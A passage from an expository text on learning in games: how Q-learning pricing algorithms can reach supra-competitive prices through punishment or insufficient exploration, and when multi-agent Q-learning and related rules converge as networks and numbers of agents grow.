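Learning also does not easily explain the restart effect, in which contributions recover after a surprise announcement that the game will start again. Someone who has learned that contributing costs her money has no obvious reason to try it again. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, the abstract of a talk at the University of Trento, attributes the recovery to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about payoffs. For example, a player who wrongly thinks that high contributions pay off when others contribute too might try them again if she expects the others to contribute after the restart.

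## Pricing algorithms: how exploration can lead to high prices

A pricing program can be in much the same position as a person facing the black box. It tries a price, records the profit, and may have no information about demand or how other sellers choose their prices. If two such programs both settle on high prices, customers pay more even though the sellers made no agreement. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so economists want to know whether and why this could happen.

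*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduces the problem to two firms and two prices. Each unit costs 1 to make. Each cell of the payoff table lists the first firm's profit, then the second's.

| | Second firm charges 1.93 | Second firm charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm charges 1.93** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **First firm charges 1.47** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

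This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both firms charging the low price at the equilibrium of a single round.

### Q-learning with one learner and with two

Most simulations of pricing programs use Q-learning, a method from the late 1980s. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from choosing price a in situation s. After earning a profit π and moving to a new situation s′, it changes that one estimate to

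(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max_b Q(s′, b)],

where α is the learning rate, δ is the weight on the next period's profits, and the maximum is over all the prices b it could charge next. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, suppose the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.338 and the best estimate in the new situation is 6. The estimate then rises to 5.16.

The program also has to explore. A common schedule is to pick a random price in period t with probability

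ε_t = exp(−βt),

and otherwise the price with the highest estimate. A small β makes exploration fade slowly.

A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment learns the best policy if it keeps trying every price in every situation while its exploration gradually fades. With two learners, each one's environment changes as the other learns. The low price earns 0.368 while the rival charges the high price, but only 0.223 once the rival has also lowered its price, so old estimates become wrong. Nothing guarantees that the programs will settle, or that they will be at an equilibrium if they do.

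### The simulations of 2020

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran such programs against each other with 15 possible prices, from just below the competitive price of 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of 1.93. Each program saw both prices from the previous period, so it estimated the value of 15 prices in each of 225 situations, which makes 3,375 estimates. Because the programs saw their rival's price, they were not payoff-based learners in the strict sense, although they learned the value of each price only from their own profits.

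The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and stopped each one when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the profit gain, which is 0% if the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning rate and how fast exploration faded.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next period, however large the first cut was. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut its price first lost more from this response than it had gained from the cut.

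Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude, meaning that they kept prices high by rewarding cooperation and punishing departures from it. Two other results in the study support this conclusion. With δ = 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the profit gain fell to 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one could by itself produce a gain of 12%. Programs without memory, which cannot punish departures, also had only modest gains.

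### High prices without any punishment

A program whose only feedback is its own profits cannot respond directly to a rival's price cut. If two such programs keep charging high prices, at least one could usually earn more by undercutting the other.

The two-price market shows how this can happen. Suppose neither program has memory or gives weight to future profits. Both estimate the value of the high price at 0.338 and that of the low price at 0.223, which is what each earned when both charged the low price. Undercutting would now earn a program 0.368, but with α = 0.15 it needs ten trials of the low price before its estimate for that price exceeds 0.338. If β is 0.0001 and the exploration rate has fallen to 0.1%, it can expect only five more trials. Ignoring the rival's own experiments, the program has about a 3% chance of making the ten trials it needs to learn that undercutting is more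 profitable.

In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) analysed a simplified version of this case. If the exploration rate stays constant, the programs do not cooperate in the long run. If the rate falls too quickly after both programs have come to assign a higher value to cooperation than to competition, they may never learn to compete. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derived a formula that uses the learning rate and the payoffs to predict whether such programs end up cooperating or defecting.

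The programs' starting estimates also affect the prices they settle on. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) tested programs without memory in a market with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. With random exploration, which gave each price roughly 170 trials, the programs almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest price above cost. Other programs, which started with estimates far above any possible profit and always chose the price with the highest estimate, settled on much higher prices. Such a program tries each price until the results lower its estimate, but it may never return to a price that did badly early on.

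High prices can also arise when two programs vary their prices together. If identical programs follow the same deterministic rule and receive the same profit data, they always charge the same price. Each then compares a profit of 0.338 when both charge the high price with 0.223 when both charge the low price, and chooses the high price. Neither ever undercuts the other, so neither has data on the profit from doing so. Hansen, Misra and Pai, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, found that sellers who ignore their rivals' prices can reach the monopoly outcome if their price experiments give a clear signal relative to the noise in demand. When the signal is weak, prices settle at the competitive equilibrium.

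Programs that estimate demand can make a related mistake if they leave out rivals' prices, because customers can then seem less sensitive to price than they are. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple programs of this kind can systematically arrive at high prices without punishing rivals, even if the firms' algorithms are not exactly synchronised.

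### Did the 2020 programs learn to punish?

Researchers disagree about why prices were high in the 2020 simulations. The programs had memory, so they could have learned to punish price cuts, or they could have explored too little.

With two prices, den Boer and colleagues could list every strategy and check which ones form an equilibrium. One candidate is win-stay, lose-shift, which charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the last period and the low price otherwise. A firm that undercuts a rival using this strategy gains 0.030 in that period. It loses 0.115 in the next period, when both firms charge the low price, and then both return to the high price. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable unless the firm cares very little about the future.

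Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) that Q-learners can learn this strategy under broad conditions. However, Chica, Guo and Lerman point out in *Learning to Charge More* (2025) that both players in this proof share one set of estimates, which start out optimistic.

When den Boer and colleagues simulated two separate learners with β = 0.0001, 41% of runs ended with both using win-stay, lose-shift. Another 2.4% ended with grim trigger, which charges the low price forever after any departure from the high price, and 3.6% ended with both always charging the low price. The remaining runs, about 53%, did not end in an equilibrium, although prices could still be high. Real punishment was therefore common, but one could not infer it from high prices alone.

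The 2020 programs seem to have come closer to optimal play. In the setting Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, about half the runs ended in an equilibrium, and on average a program could have raised its long-run profit by only 0.2% by changing its strategy, which suggests the programs were not missing a large, easy profit. But den Boer and colleagues object that an equilibrium need not involve punishment, and that strategies without any collusive purpose can produce the same pattern after a price cut.

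In an October 2026 audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level instead of cutting it. The rival still cut its own price, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and did so in 960 of 1,024 pairs. A firm has no reason to punish a competitor for raising its price. The programs may instead charge lower prices in any unfamiliar situation, because their estimates there rest mostly on random exploration.

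In 2023, Calvano and colleagues discussed an earlier finding that pricing programs respond to price increases as well as price cuts. They replied that the grim trigger strategy does the same, so the response can still be part of genuine collusion, but they admitted that it was puzzling. Responding to both can still make a price cut unprofitable, but it is weaker evidence that the programs learned to respond to cheating in particular.

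Chica and colleagues proved that Q-learning can lead to high prices with or without punishment, depending on the estimates the programs have when exploration ends. In their model, programs see last period's prices, and all estimates can start at zero. If every program happens to charge the high price throughout exploration, the estimate for that price becomes positive while the others stay at zero, so the programs keep charging it. With two firms, two prices and ten periods of exploration, the probability of this is at least 1 in 4^10, or about one in a million. The proof doesn't show that high prices often emerge this way, and the same argument applies to the competitive price.

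### More exploration

If high prices are a mistake, more exploration should remove them. In simulations by Abada and colleagues, programs cooperated less when their exploration rate fell to only 10% than when it fell to 1% or 0.1%. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) likewise cites a study in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

Den Boer and colleagues found the opposite when they reduced exploration to zero more slowly. The table shows how often both programs ended up with grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift.

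| β | Period from which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium | Runs ending in either strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |

The first column of results explains part of the delay. While a rival still picks many prices at random, responding to its last price helps little, so win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the exploration rate falls below 29%. Reducing exploration more slowly delays this point but gives the programs more chances to learn the strategy afterwards.

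These results are compatible because Abada and colleagues varied the level at which exploration stops falling, while den Boer and colleagues varied how slowly exploration falls to zero. Den Boer and colleagues also tried a fixed exploration rate and found that it could lead to much less collusion. Continued exploration can thus prevent high prices, but a long exploration phase that eventually ends can help programs learn to punish.

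Owners may not want their programs to explore at the rate that is best for competition. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) studies two owners who choose their programs' exploration rates to maximise long-run profit. In every equilibrium, both earned more than the competitive profit. In simulations, they tended to choose higher exploration rates than would have been best for their joint profit.

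### Other learning rules

Q-learning updates one estimate at a time. If a program could work out what its other prices would have earned, it could update its estimates for every price at once and would soon learn that undercutting is profitable. Such programs are less likely to reach high prices by mistake, but they need information about the market that a payoff-based learner doesn't have. Calvano and colleagues note that these programs can still learn genuine collusion.

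Abada and colleagues tested three other kinds of learner, including actor-critic programs, which use one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. With these learners, the apparent collusion disappeared. The actor-critic program also consistently earned more than Q-learning, so an owner using Q-learning would have had a reason to switch.

More sophisticated rules can still lead to high prices. Calvano and colleagues cite a study in which actor-critic programs learned to collude much faster than Q-learners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that adjusts a program's strategy directly, reached a profit gain above 80% in about 5,000 periods. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, so a rival could easily exploit it by undercutting.

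### New rivals and more sellers

Programs that have learned together may depend on each other's learned behavior. In the 2020 simulations, different pairs settled on different prices and responded differently to departures from them. If programs from different pairs meet, each may treat the other's normal price as a departure. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites a study in which collusion gave way to competitive pricing when programs met opponents they had not trained with.

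The audit tested its 2,048 programs against a rival that used grim trigger. Within four periods, 1,577 of them undercut the rival and set off permanent punishment. Programs that had learned to avoid price cuts in general should have done better.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning programs used win-stay, lose-shift, but that their outcomes varied greatly against people, who followed many different strategies.

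More sellers make collusion harder but do not eliminate it. In the 2020 simulations, the average profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. Part of the fall came from each program having to learn more estimates, 3,375 with two firms, about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. With more exploration, the gain with three firms rose to about 75%.

### Learning time and real markets

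In one typical setting, the 2020 programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. This would take 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. At one change a minute, it would take about 19 months, but the firms would lose money on random prices throughout. The simulations use δ = 0.95, so a profit 1,000 periods away has practically no value today. In the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues therefore conclude that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective.

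A firm could first train its program in a simulated market, but the program would then face unfamiliar rivals in the real one. Den Boer and colleagues also point out that in the simulations, competitors start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings. They suggest that coordinating this closely might itself require an explicit cartel agreement.

Automated pricing is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. It is less clear how many use Q-learning. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites evidence that companies use such algorithms, but describes Q-learning as too slow to learn live in real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread.

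Studies of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers have found signs that pricing algorithms can raise prices. As Calvano and colleagues note, these studies typically can't identify the mechanism, so they don't show whether the algorithms punish price cuts or just fail to learn that cutting prices is profitable.

### Learners that test their beliefs

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* proves that firms can also reach high prices through more sophisticated learning, in which they form beliefs about their rivals and test those beliefs statistically.

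Each firm starts with a belief about how its rivals will act in every situation and makes a logit choice based on the long-run profits it expects. All firms then keep their strategies fixed for a long epoch and collect observations. A firm may observe its rivals' actions, noisy signals of them, or only its own payoffs, as long as these observations would eventually let it tell any two rival strategies apart. Even a firm that observes only its own payoffs must know how they depend on everyone's actions, so the rule is not payoff-based.

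At the end of an epoch, each firm tests its belief with some fixed probability. If the observations are too unlikely under the belief, the firm discards it and draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability

ξ^f(V),

where ξ is a small number, V is the long-run profit the firm expects, and f is a positive function that rises with V. Firms that expect low profits therefore explore more often.

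Wrong beliefs don't last, because the tests reject them. If all beliefs are nearly right, every firm's behaviour is close to a best response to what its rivals actually do, so the firms are at an approximate equilibrium. They can leave it when one firm explores, and the firm with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to do so. The exploring firm's new behaviour can make the other firms' beliefs fail their tests, after which they all draw new beliefs and may reach any other equilibrium. Mistaken test results could also disrupt an equilibrium, but the epochs are long enough to make them much rarer than exploration.

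The resistance to leaving an equilibrium is therefore the lowest f(V) among the firms. By the tree calculation in the background section, the stochastically stable equilibria are those with the highest resistance. If all firms use the same f, these are the equilibria that maximise the lowest expected profit among the firms.

Suppose two firms have the payoffs from the radio example, 0.9 and 0.3 at one equilibrium and 0.5 each at the other. With f(V) = V, the resistances to leaving these equilibria are 0.3 and 0.5, so the second is stochastically stable. But the firms spend much more time there than at the first only if ξ is tiny. At ξ = 1%, ignoring constant factors, they spend about 2.5 times as long there.

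A firm can also gain by changing its rule, like the turbine with the more demanding rule. If the first firm uses f(V) = V/2, the lowest values become 0.3 at the first equilibrium and 0.25 at the second. The first equilibrium is now the stable one, and the firm's profit rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The theorem implies collusion when firms can sustain it as an equilibrium. In the paper's main application, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. They see noisy signals of everyone's output and remember the last L signals. The firms could produce the competitive amounts forever, which is an equilibrium. They could also produce less, and return to the competitive amounts for several periods whenever a signal suggests that someone has produced a different amount. If cheating gives a firm a one-time gain of 5 and cooperation is worth 2 more per period than competition,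 three periods of punishment are enough to deter a sufficiently patient firm.

If every firm earns more from cooperation than from competition, cooperation can also raise the lowest profit among the firms, so the learning rule favours it. The paper proves that with enough memory and patience and sufficiently accurate signals, a designer can choose the learning parameters so that every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. The lowest profit is then higher than it would be under competition. If the firms are identical and can maximise their joint profit by producing equal amounts, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Longer memory never reduces the lowest expected profit that the rule selects, because firms can always ignore the older signals.

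This is collusion in the strict sense, since the firms would lose by cheating. But the firms must do much more than learn from their profits. They must know how the market works, begin and end their epochs together, and repeatedly restart the game to collect data. They must also hold a belief about every possible history. With two firms and 15 output levels each, there are at least 225 histories if the firms remember one period, and more than 11 million if they remember three.

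## Q-learners on a network: stability and speed as the number of agents grows

With four sellers, each pricing program already had more than 750,000 estimates to learn. To study hundreds of Q-learners, researchers use a simpler version of Q-learning without memory of past play, and ask whether the agents' strategies settle down.

### Q-learning as a smooth motion

In this version, each agent keeps one estimate per action and picks an action by logit choice at temperature T (the "exploration rate" in this literature). After each round, the agent moves every estimate a small step towards what that action would have earned on average against the others' current strategies. The agents therefore learn about actions they didn't take, which payoff-based agents can't do.

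When the steps are small, the strategies approximately follow the Q-learning dynamics

(1/x_i) dx_i/dt = r_i − Σ_j x_j r_j + T Σ_j x_j ln(x_j/x_i),

where x_i is the probability of action i and r_i is its average payoff against the others' current strategies. The first two terms make an action more likely if it earns more than the agent's average. The last term makes rarely used actions more likely and common ones less likely.

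The two effects cancel when every x_i is proportional to exp(r_i/T). At such a resting point, called a quantal response equilibrium, each agent makes a logit choice against the logit choices of the others.

The two drivers each get 1 on a road of their own and 0 if they share. At T = 0.25 there are three resting points. In two of them, one driver takes the left road 98% of the time and the other takes the right road just as often. In the third, each driver chooses either road with probability 50%. Above T = 0.5, this third point is the only resting point.

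A high temperature removes the other resting points because it makes each driver less responsive to the other. At T = 1, if one driver's probability of going left rises by 10 percentage points, the other's logit choice changes by at most 5 points, and the first driver's response to that is at most 2.5 points, so any deviation dies out. At T = 0.25, a small deviation from the coin tosses doubles at each step until the drivers have split up.

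Agents choose worse actions more often when the temperature is high. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both agents play B at the equilibrium, each plays B 89% of the time at the resting point for T = 0.1 and 56% of the time for T = 1. In general, an agent with n actions can earn up to T ln n less than it would with its best reply. A designer would therefore want the lowest temperature at which learning still settles.

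### What more players do

Matching pennies can be extended to a ring of n players. Each player wants to match the next, except the last, who wants to differ from the first. The payoff is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It is an equilibrium for everyone to toss a fair coin, and this is also a resting point at every temperature T. The equation above implies that small deviations from this point die out only if T is greater than cos(π/n)/2.

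| Players in the ring | Temperature needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | above 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |

More players make the ring harder to stabilise, but the required temperature never exceeds 0.5, because each player still responds to only one other.

Suppose instead that every player plays against all the others, and for each opponent she tosses a coin once to decide whether she wants to match or differ. The temperature needed is then about √n/2, by a standard result about random matrices, which is 5 for 100 players and 50 for 10,000.

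*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studied a closely related learning rule in games where every player affects every other and the payoffs are drawn at random, then held fixed. Depending on the settings, the strategies approached a single resting point or one of several, cycled, or moved chaotically, never repeating and with tiny differences at the start growing until prediction became impossible. In games with many actions, the range of settings in which the strategies settled shrank towards zero as the number of players grew. At low temperatures, they could fail to settle with as few as five players.

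In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation. They split the gains an agent can make by changing only its own action into a part that a potential function accounts for and a cyclic part. The first part's share gives each game a score, which is 1 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 for matching pennies. In a million random games of each size, the average score fell as they added agents or actions. They then simulated a learning rule that raises the probability of actions with above-average payoffs. The rule usually converged in games scoring above 0.6 and rarely in games scoring below 0.4.

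A lack of pure equilibria explains only some of these failures. About 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium, and even among games that had one, convergence was less likely when the score was low. Young's trial-and-error rule would eventually find a pure equilibrium in these games, because it searches at random instead of moving steadily toward higher payoffs.

### Sparse networks

In most large systems, an agent deals with only a few of the others. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, put Q-learners on a network where each agent has N₀ neighbours, plays a separate two-player game with each of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. They drew the payoffs at random, with a correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs that ranges from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated). For games with very many actions, they found that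 the resting point is unstable if

1/N₀ < ⟨1 / (T/x̄ − N₀Γχ)²⟩,

where x̄ stands for the strategy at the resting point, χ measures how strongly strategies respond to a small lasting push, and the angle brackets denote an average over the random games.

This condition does not include the total number of agents. If payoffs are unrelated, the term with Γ disappears and the temperature needed grows as √N₀, so four times as many neighbours require twice the temperature. The closer the games are to zero-sum, the lower the temperature can be.

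Hussain and Belardinelli tested the prediction on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, and on a full network, where every agent is linked to every other. In one test, 50 agents played a variant of rock-paper-scissors. On the ring they settled at a temperature of about 0.3, but on the full network they needed a much higher one. In random games with 50 actions, the temperature needed rose with the number of agents on the full network but not on the ring. The simulations ran for 75,000 steps, so some runs counted as failures may just have been slow.

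The condition only says when learning fails, and it assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, proved a guarantee for any network on which every link carries the same two-player game. The resting point is unique, and the Q-learning dynamics reach it from every starting point, if every agent's temperature satisfies

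T > δ × ρ.

Here δ measures how far the two players' interests coincide. It is the spectral norm of the matrix formed by adding the two players' payoffs in each cell of the payoff table, which is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. In a zero-sum game δ is 0, so any positive temperature works. The other factor, ρ, is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. If every agent has N₀ neighbours, ρ is N₀.

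In the proof, each agent at a resting point maximises its payoff plus a bonus for randomness, −T Σ_i x_i ln x_i, where T is the temperature. The bonus is highest when all actions are equally likely. It pulls strategies together with a strength of at least T, while the payoffs can push them apart with a strength of at most δρ. The resulting condition, T > δρ, is conservative. For the two drivers, δ is 2 and ρ is 1, so it requires a temperature above 2, although 0.5 is enough.

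To see how ρ grows, Leonte and colleagues drew networks at random. In the Erdős–Rényi model, every pair of agents is linked with the same probability p. With N agents, the probability is at least 1 − ε that ρ is no greater than

(N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p) log(2N/ε)) + (2/3) log(2N/ε).

The first term is the average number of neighbours. The other two allow for agents who happen to have more neighbours than average, and they grow only slowly with N. With an average of 10 neighbours and ε = 5%, the bound is 29 for 200 agents and 41 for two million. (The theorems for random networks leave out the factor δ, but the proof requires it.)

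Leonte and colleagues simulated up to 200 agents. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, δ is 0.2, so with 150 agents and p = 5% the bound requires a temperature of about 4.9. In the simulations, a temperature below 2 was enough. With p = 75%, learning could fail with as few as 25 agents, each with about 18 neighbours on average, compared with about 7 in the 150-agent network. The pattern was similar when each link had its own game, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

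They also used the Stochastic Block model, which divides agents into communities and uses different link probabilities within and between them. With 200 agents in five communities, the sparsely linked communities settled at lower temperatures than the dense ones. A designer might therefore need high temperatures only in the dense communities, although the theorem requires every agent to meet the same bound.

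Payoffs in these models add up across links. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, multiplying that number by ten while making each link matter a tenth as much leaves the bound unchanged. The neighbours' combined influence is therefore what has to stay small. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, choosing all three actions equally often is both an equilibrium and the resting point at every temperature, so a high temperature doesn't make the agents less accurate there, although it would in most games.

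### A payoff-based rule with a constant pull

The mutation-bias rule of Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, needs only the agent's own payoffs. It starts from the same kind of reinforcement as the learning automata that Chasparis studied, but replaces their occasional random picks with a constant pull towards a fixed mixed strategy c. After an agent plays an action and earns r, which must not be negative, it changes the probability of each action h to

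x_h + θr(1_h − x_h) + θM(c_h − x_h),

where 1_h is 1 for the action it played and 0 for the others, θ is the step size and M is the strength of the pull. Suppose an agent plays heads with probability 70%, c is a fair coin, θ = 0.01 and M = 0.05. If it plays heads and earns 0.8, the reinforcement adds 0.24 percentage points and the pull takes away 0.01.

On average, the probabilities follow

dx_h/dt = x_h(r_h − Σ_j x_j r_j) + M(c_h − x_h),

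which resembles the Q-learning dynamics with a simpler last term. Bauer and colleagues proved that over any fixed stretch of time, the actual, random path stays as close to this smooth one as desired, with high probability, if θ is small enough. Many analyses of Q-learning skip this step by assuming that agents see average payoffs.

They also proved a result for stable games, in which, roughly, actions become less attractive as agents shift towards them. Zero-sum games are one example. For any positive distance from equilibrium, c, M and θ can be chosen so that, with probability one, the strategies come within that distance infinitely often. This is weaker than convergence, because the theorem doesn't establish how long the strategies stay there or how long they take to return. The pull also moves the resting point slightly away from equilibrium. A smaller M reduces this error but slows learning.

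In simulations, the rule took about 500,000 rounds to get near the equilibrium of matching pennies and 900,000 for a nine-action version of rock-paper-scissors. Two better-known rules, one of them a form of Q-learning, were faster in matching pennies but failed in the nine-action game, at least at the settings tested.

All the rules failed to converge in the three-player ring and ended up cycling. The calculation for the ring explains why the mutation-bias rule failed. If c gives both actions equal probability, M plays the same role near equilibrium as the temperature. Two players then need only a positive M to converge, but three need M above 0.25, and Bauer and colleagues used 0.05.

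### How much the agents must tell one another

Even learning that converges may take too long. Hart and Mansour (2010) proved in *How long to equilibrium?* that uncoupled rules, including Young's, can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players to reach a Nash equilibrium, whether pure or mixed.

The proof is based on counting the bits that players must communicate. At the start, each player knows at most her own payoffs, and she can learn about the others' payoffs only through their actions. If each player has two actions, n players reveal at most n bits per round, so any task that requires B bits of communication takes at least B/n rounds.

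An extension of the game with the switch shows how B can become exponential. Twenty players each control a switch and earn 1 whatever happens. Four more players form two pairs. Each pair plays the Prisoner's Dilemma at the switch settings on its own list and matching pennies at all other settings. At a pure equilibrium, both pairs must be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the players have to find a setting on both lists.

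There are 2^20 (about a million) settings, and neither pair knows the other's list. A standard theorem about communication shows that finding a common entry in two arbitrary lists takes a number of bits proportional to the number of possible entries, even if the players randomise. At 24 bits per round, this takes roughly 40,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. With 50 switches, it takes about 20 trillion rounds.

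A mixed equilibrium is easy to reach in this game because the switches can stay where they are and any pair playing matching pennies can choose their moves by tossing coins. Hart and Mansour therefore need other games to prove their bound for mixed equilibria.

By contrast, Hart and Mansour showed that the number of bits needed to reach a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of players. This may be because, under regret-based rules like those described for matching pennies, each player reduces her own regrets and nobody has to search for one combination of strategies that suits everyone.

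The lower bound would hold even if the players could compute anything instantly, so it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Other hardness results concern computing time and depend on such conjectures.

The bound depends on players having enormous payoff tables. In a general game of 200 players with two actions each, a player's table has 2^200 entries. If she instead has ten neighbours and plays a separate game with each, 40 numbers describe all her payoffs, and the players could in principle tell one another all their payoffs in a reasonable time. The bound therefore doesn't rule out fast learning on sparse networks, though Leonte and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover speed.

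### Many small, interchangeable agents

Payoffs also have a short description when agents are interchangeable. If 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, 2,000 numbers are enough to give the travel time on each road for every possible number of users. Each driver can then respond to the number of drivers on each road instead of to 999 individual choices.

Large crowds are also more predictable. If each driver goes left with probability 50%, the share on the left road typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points with 10 drivers, but only 1.6 points with 1,000. Mguni, Jennings and Munoz de Cote (2018), in *Decentralised Learning in Systems with Many, Many Strategic Agents*, used this predictability to replace the other agents with an average population. They proved that the resulting game with infinitely many agents is a potential game, so solving a single optimisation problem gives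 an equilibrium. Using that solution in the real game with N agents causes an error of at most a constant divided by √N, so the bound is ten times smaller with 100 times as many agents.

The procedure has an agent improve its strategy by trial and error against an assumed distribution of the population, then updates that distribution to reflect the new strategy, and repeats. In a simulation, 1,000 agents chose where to go in an area whose attractive spots lost value as they filled up. The strategy stabilised after about 2,000 rounds of training. In a control problem with a known solution, the agents' average position was within about 0.01 of the correct one, but the variance of their positions was 15% too high.

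The number of agents stops mattering here because agents are alike and each has a negligible effect on the rest. The method would not suit a wind farm, where the front turbine affects the others far more than the back one does. The agents also need an estimate of how the whole population is distributed, which a commuter who sees only her own travel time doesn't have.

### Agents whose states change independently

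*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) allows agents to differ and to affect one another's payoffs in any way, but restricts how their states change. Each agent has its own state, and its next state depends only on its own current state and action. For example, the charge in a household's battery depends on how that household uses it, while the price of electricity depends on what all households do.

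Suppose 20 households each have five charge levels and two actions. Each household has ten combinations of charge level and action, but all 20 together have 10^20. Because the households' charge levels change independently, a household's long-run payoff depends on how often each of its own ten combinations occurs, given what the others do.

In Etesami's algorithm, an agent keeps a target for these frequencies and acts accordingly. After each round, it divides its payoff by the target frequency of the state it was in and the action it took, as in Etesami and Srikant's scoring rule for workers, and shifts the target towards the states and actions that seem to give higher payoffs. At the same time, it learns how its own state changes. It sees only its own states, actions and payoffs, and the agents need no common clock.

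After t rounds, an agent's average regret is at most

C₁/√t + C₂/t,

with high probability, where regret compares its payoff with that of the best fixed strategy that keeps using every action at some minimum rate. Apart from logarithmic factors, C₁ and C₂ grow no faster than the number of agents. They depend on the number of states and actions each agent has, but not on the number of combinations.

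The theorem applies only once t is at least 256S³AH⁴/δ⁴, where S and A are the largest numbers of states and actions any agent has, H is the longest average time an agent needs to visit all its states, and δ is now the minimum frequency of each state and action. For the households, with H = 20 and δ = 1%, this is about 10^18 rounds. The growth with the number of agents is mild, but the theorem starts to apply far too late to be of practical use, though the algorithm may do much better than it guarantees.

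Nash equilibrium can still be hard to reach when agents have independent states. If every agent has only one state, the model is an ordinary repeated game with arbitrary payoffs, so Hart and Mansour's lower bound still applies. For arbitrary payoffs, Etesami therefore proves only that average play approaches an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, the weak kind in which two people could keep tying at rock-paper-scissors without regret.

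Etesami must also restrict the payoffs to prove that the strategies in use approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. This condition, variational stability, requires that whenever the agents are away from equilibrium, the changes that would raise their own payoffs also bring them closer to it on the whole. The step size must then shrink over time, and the theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.
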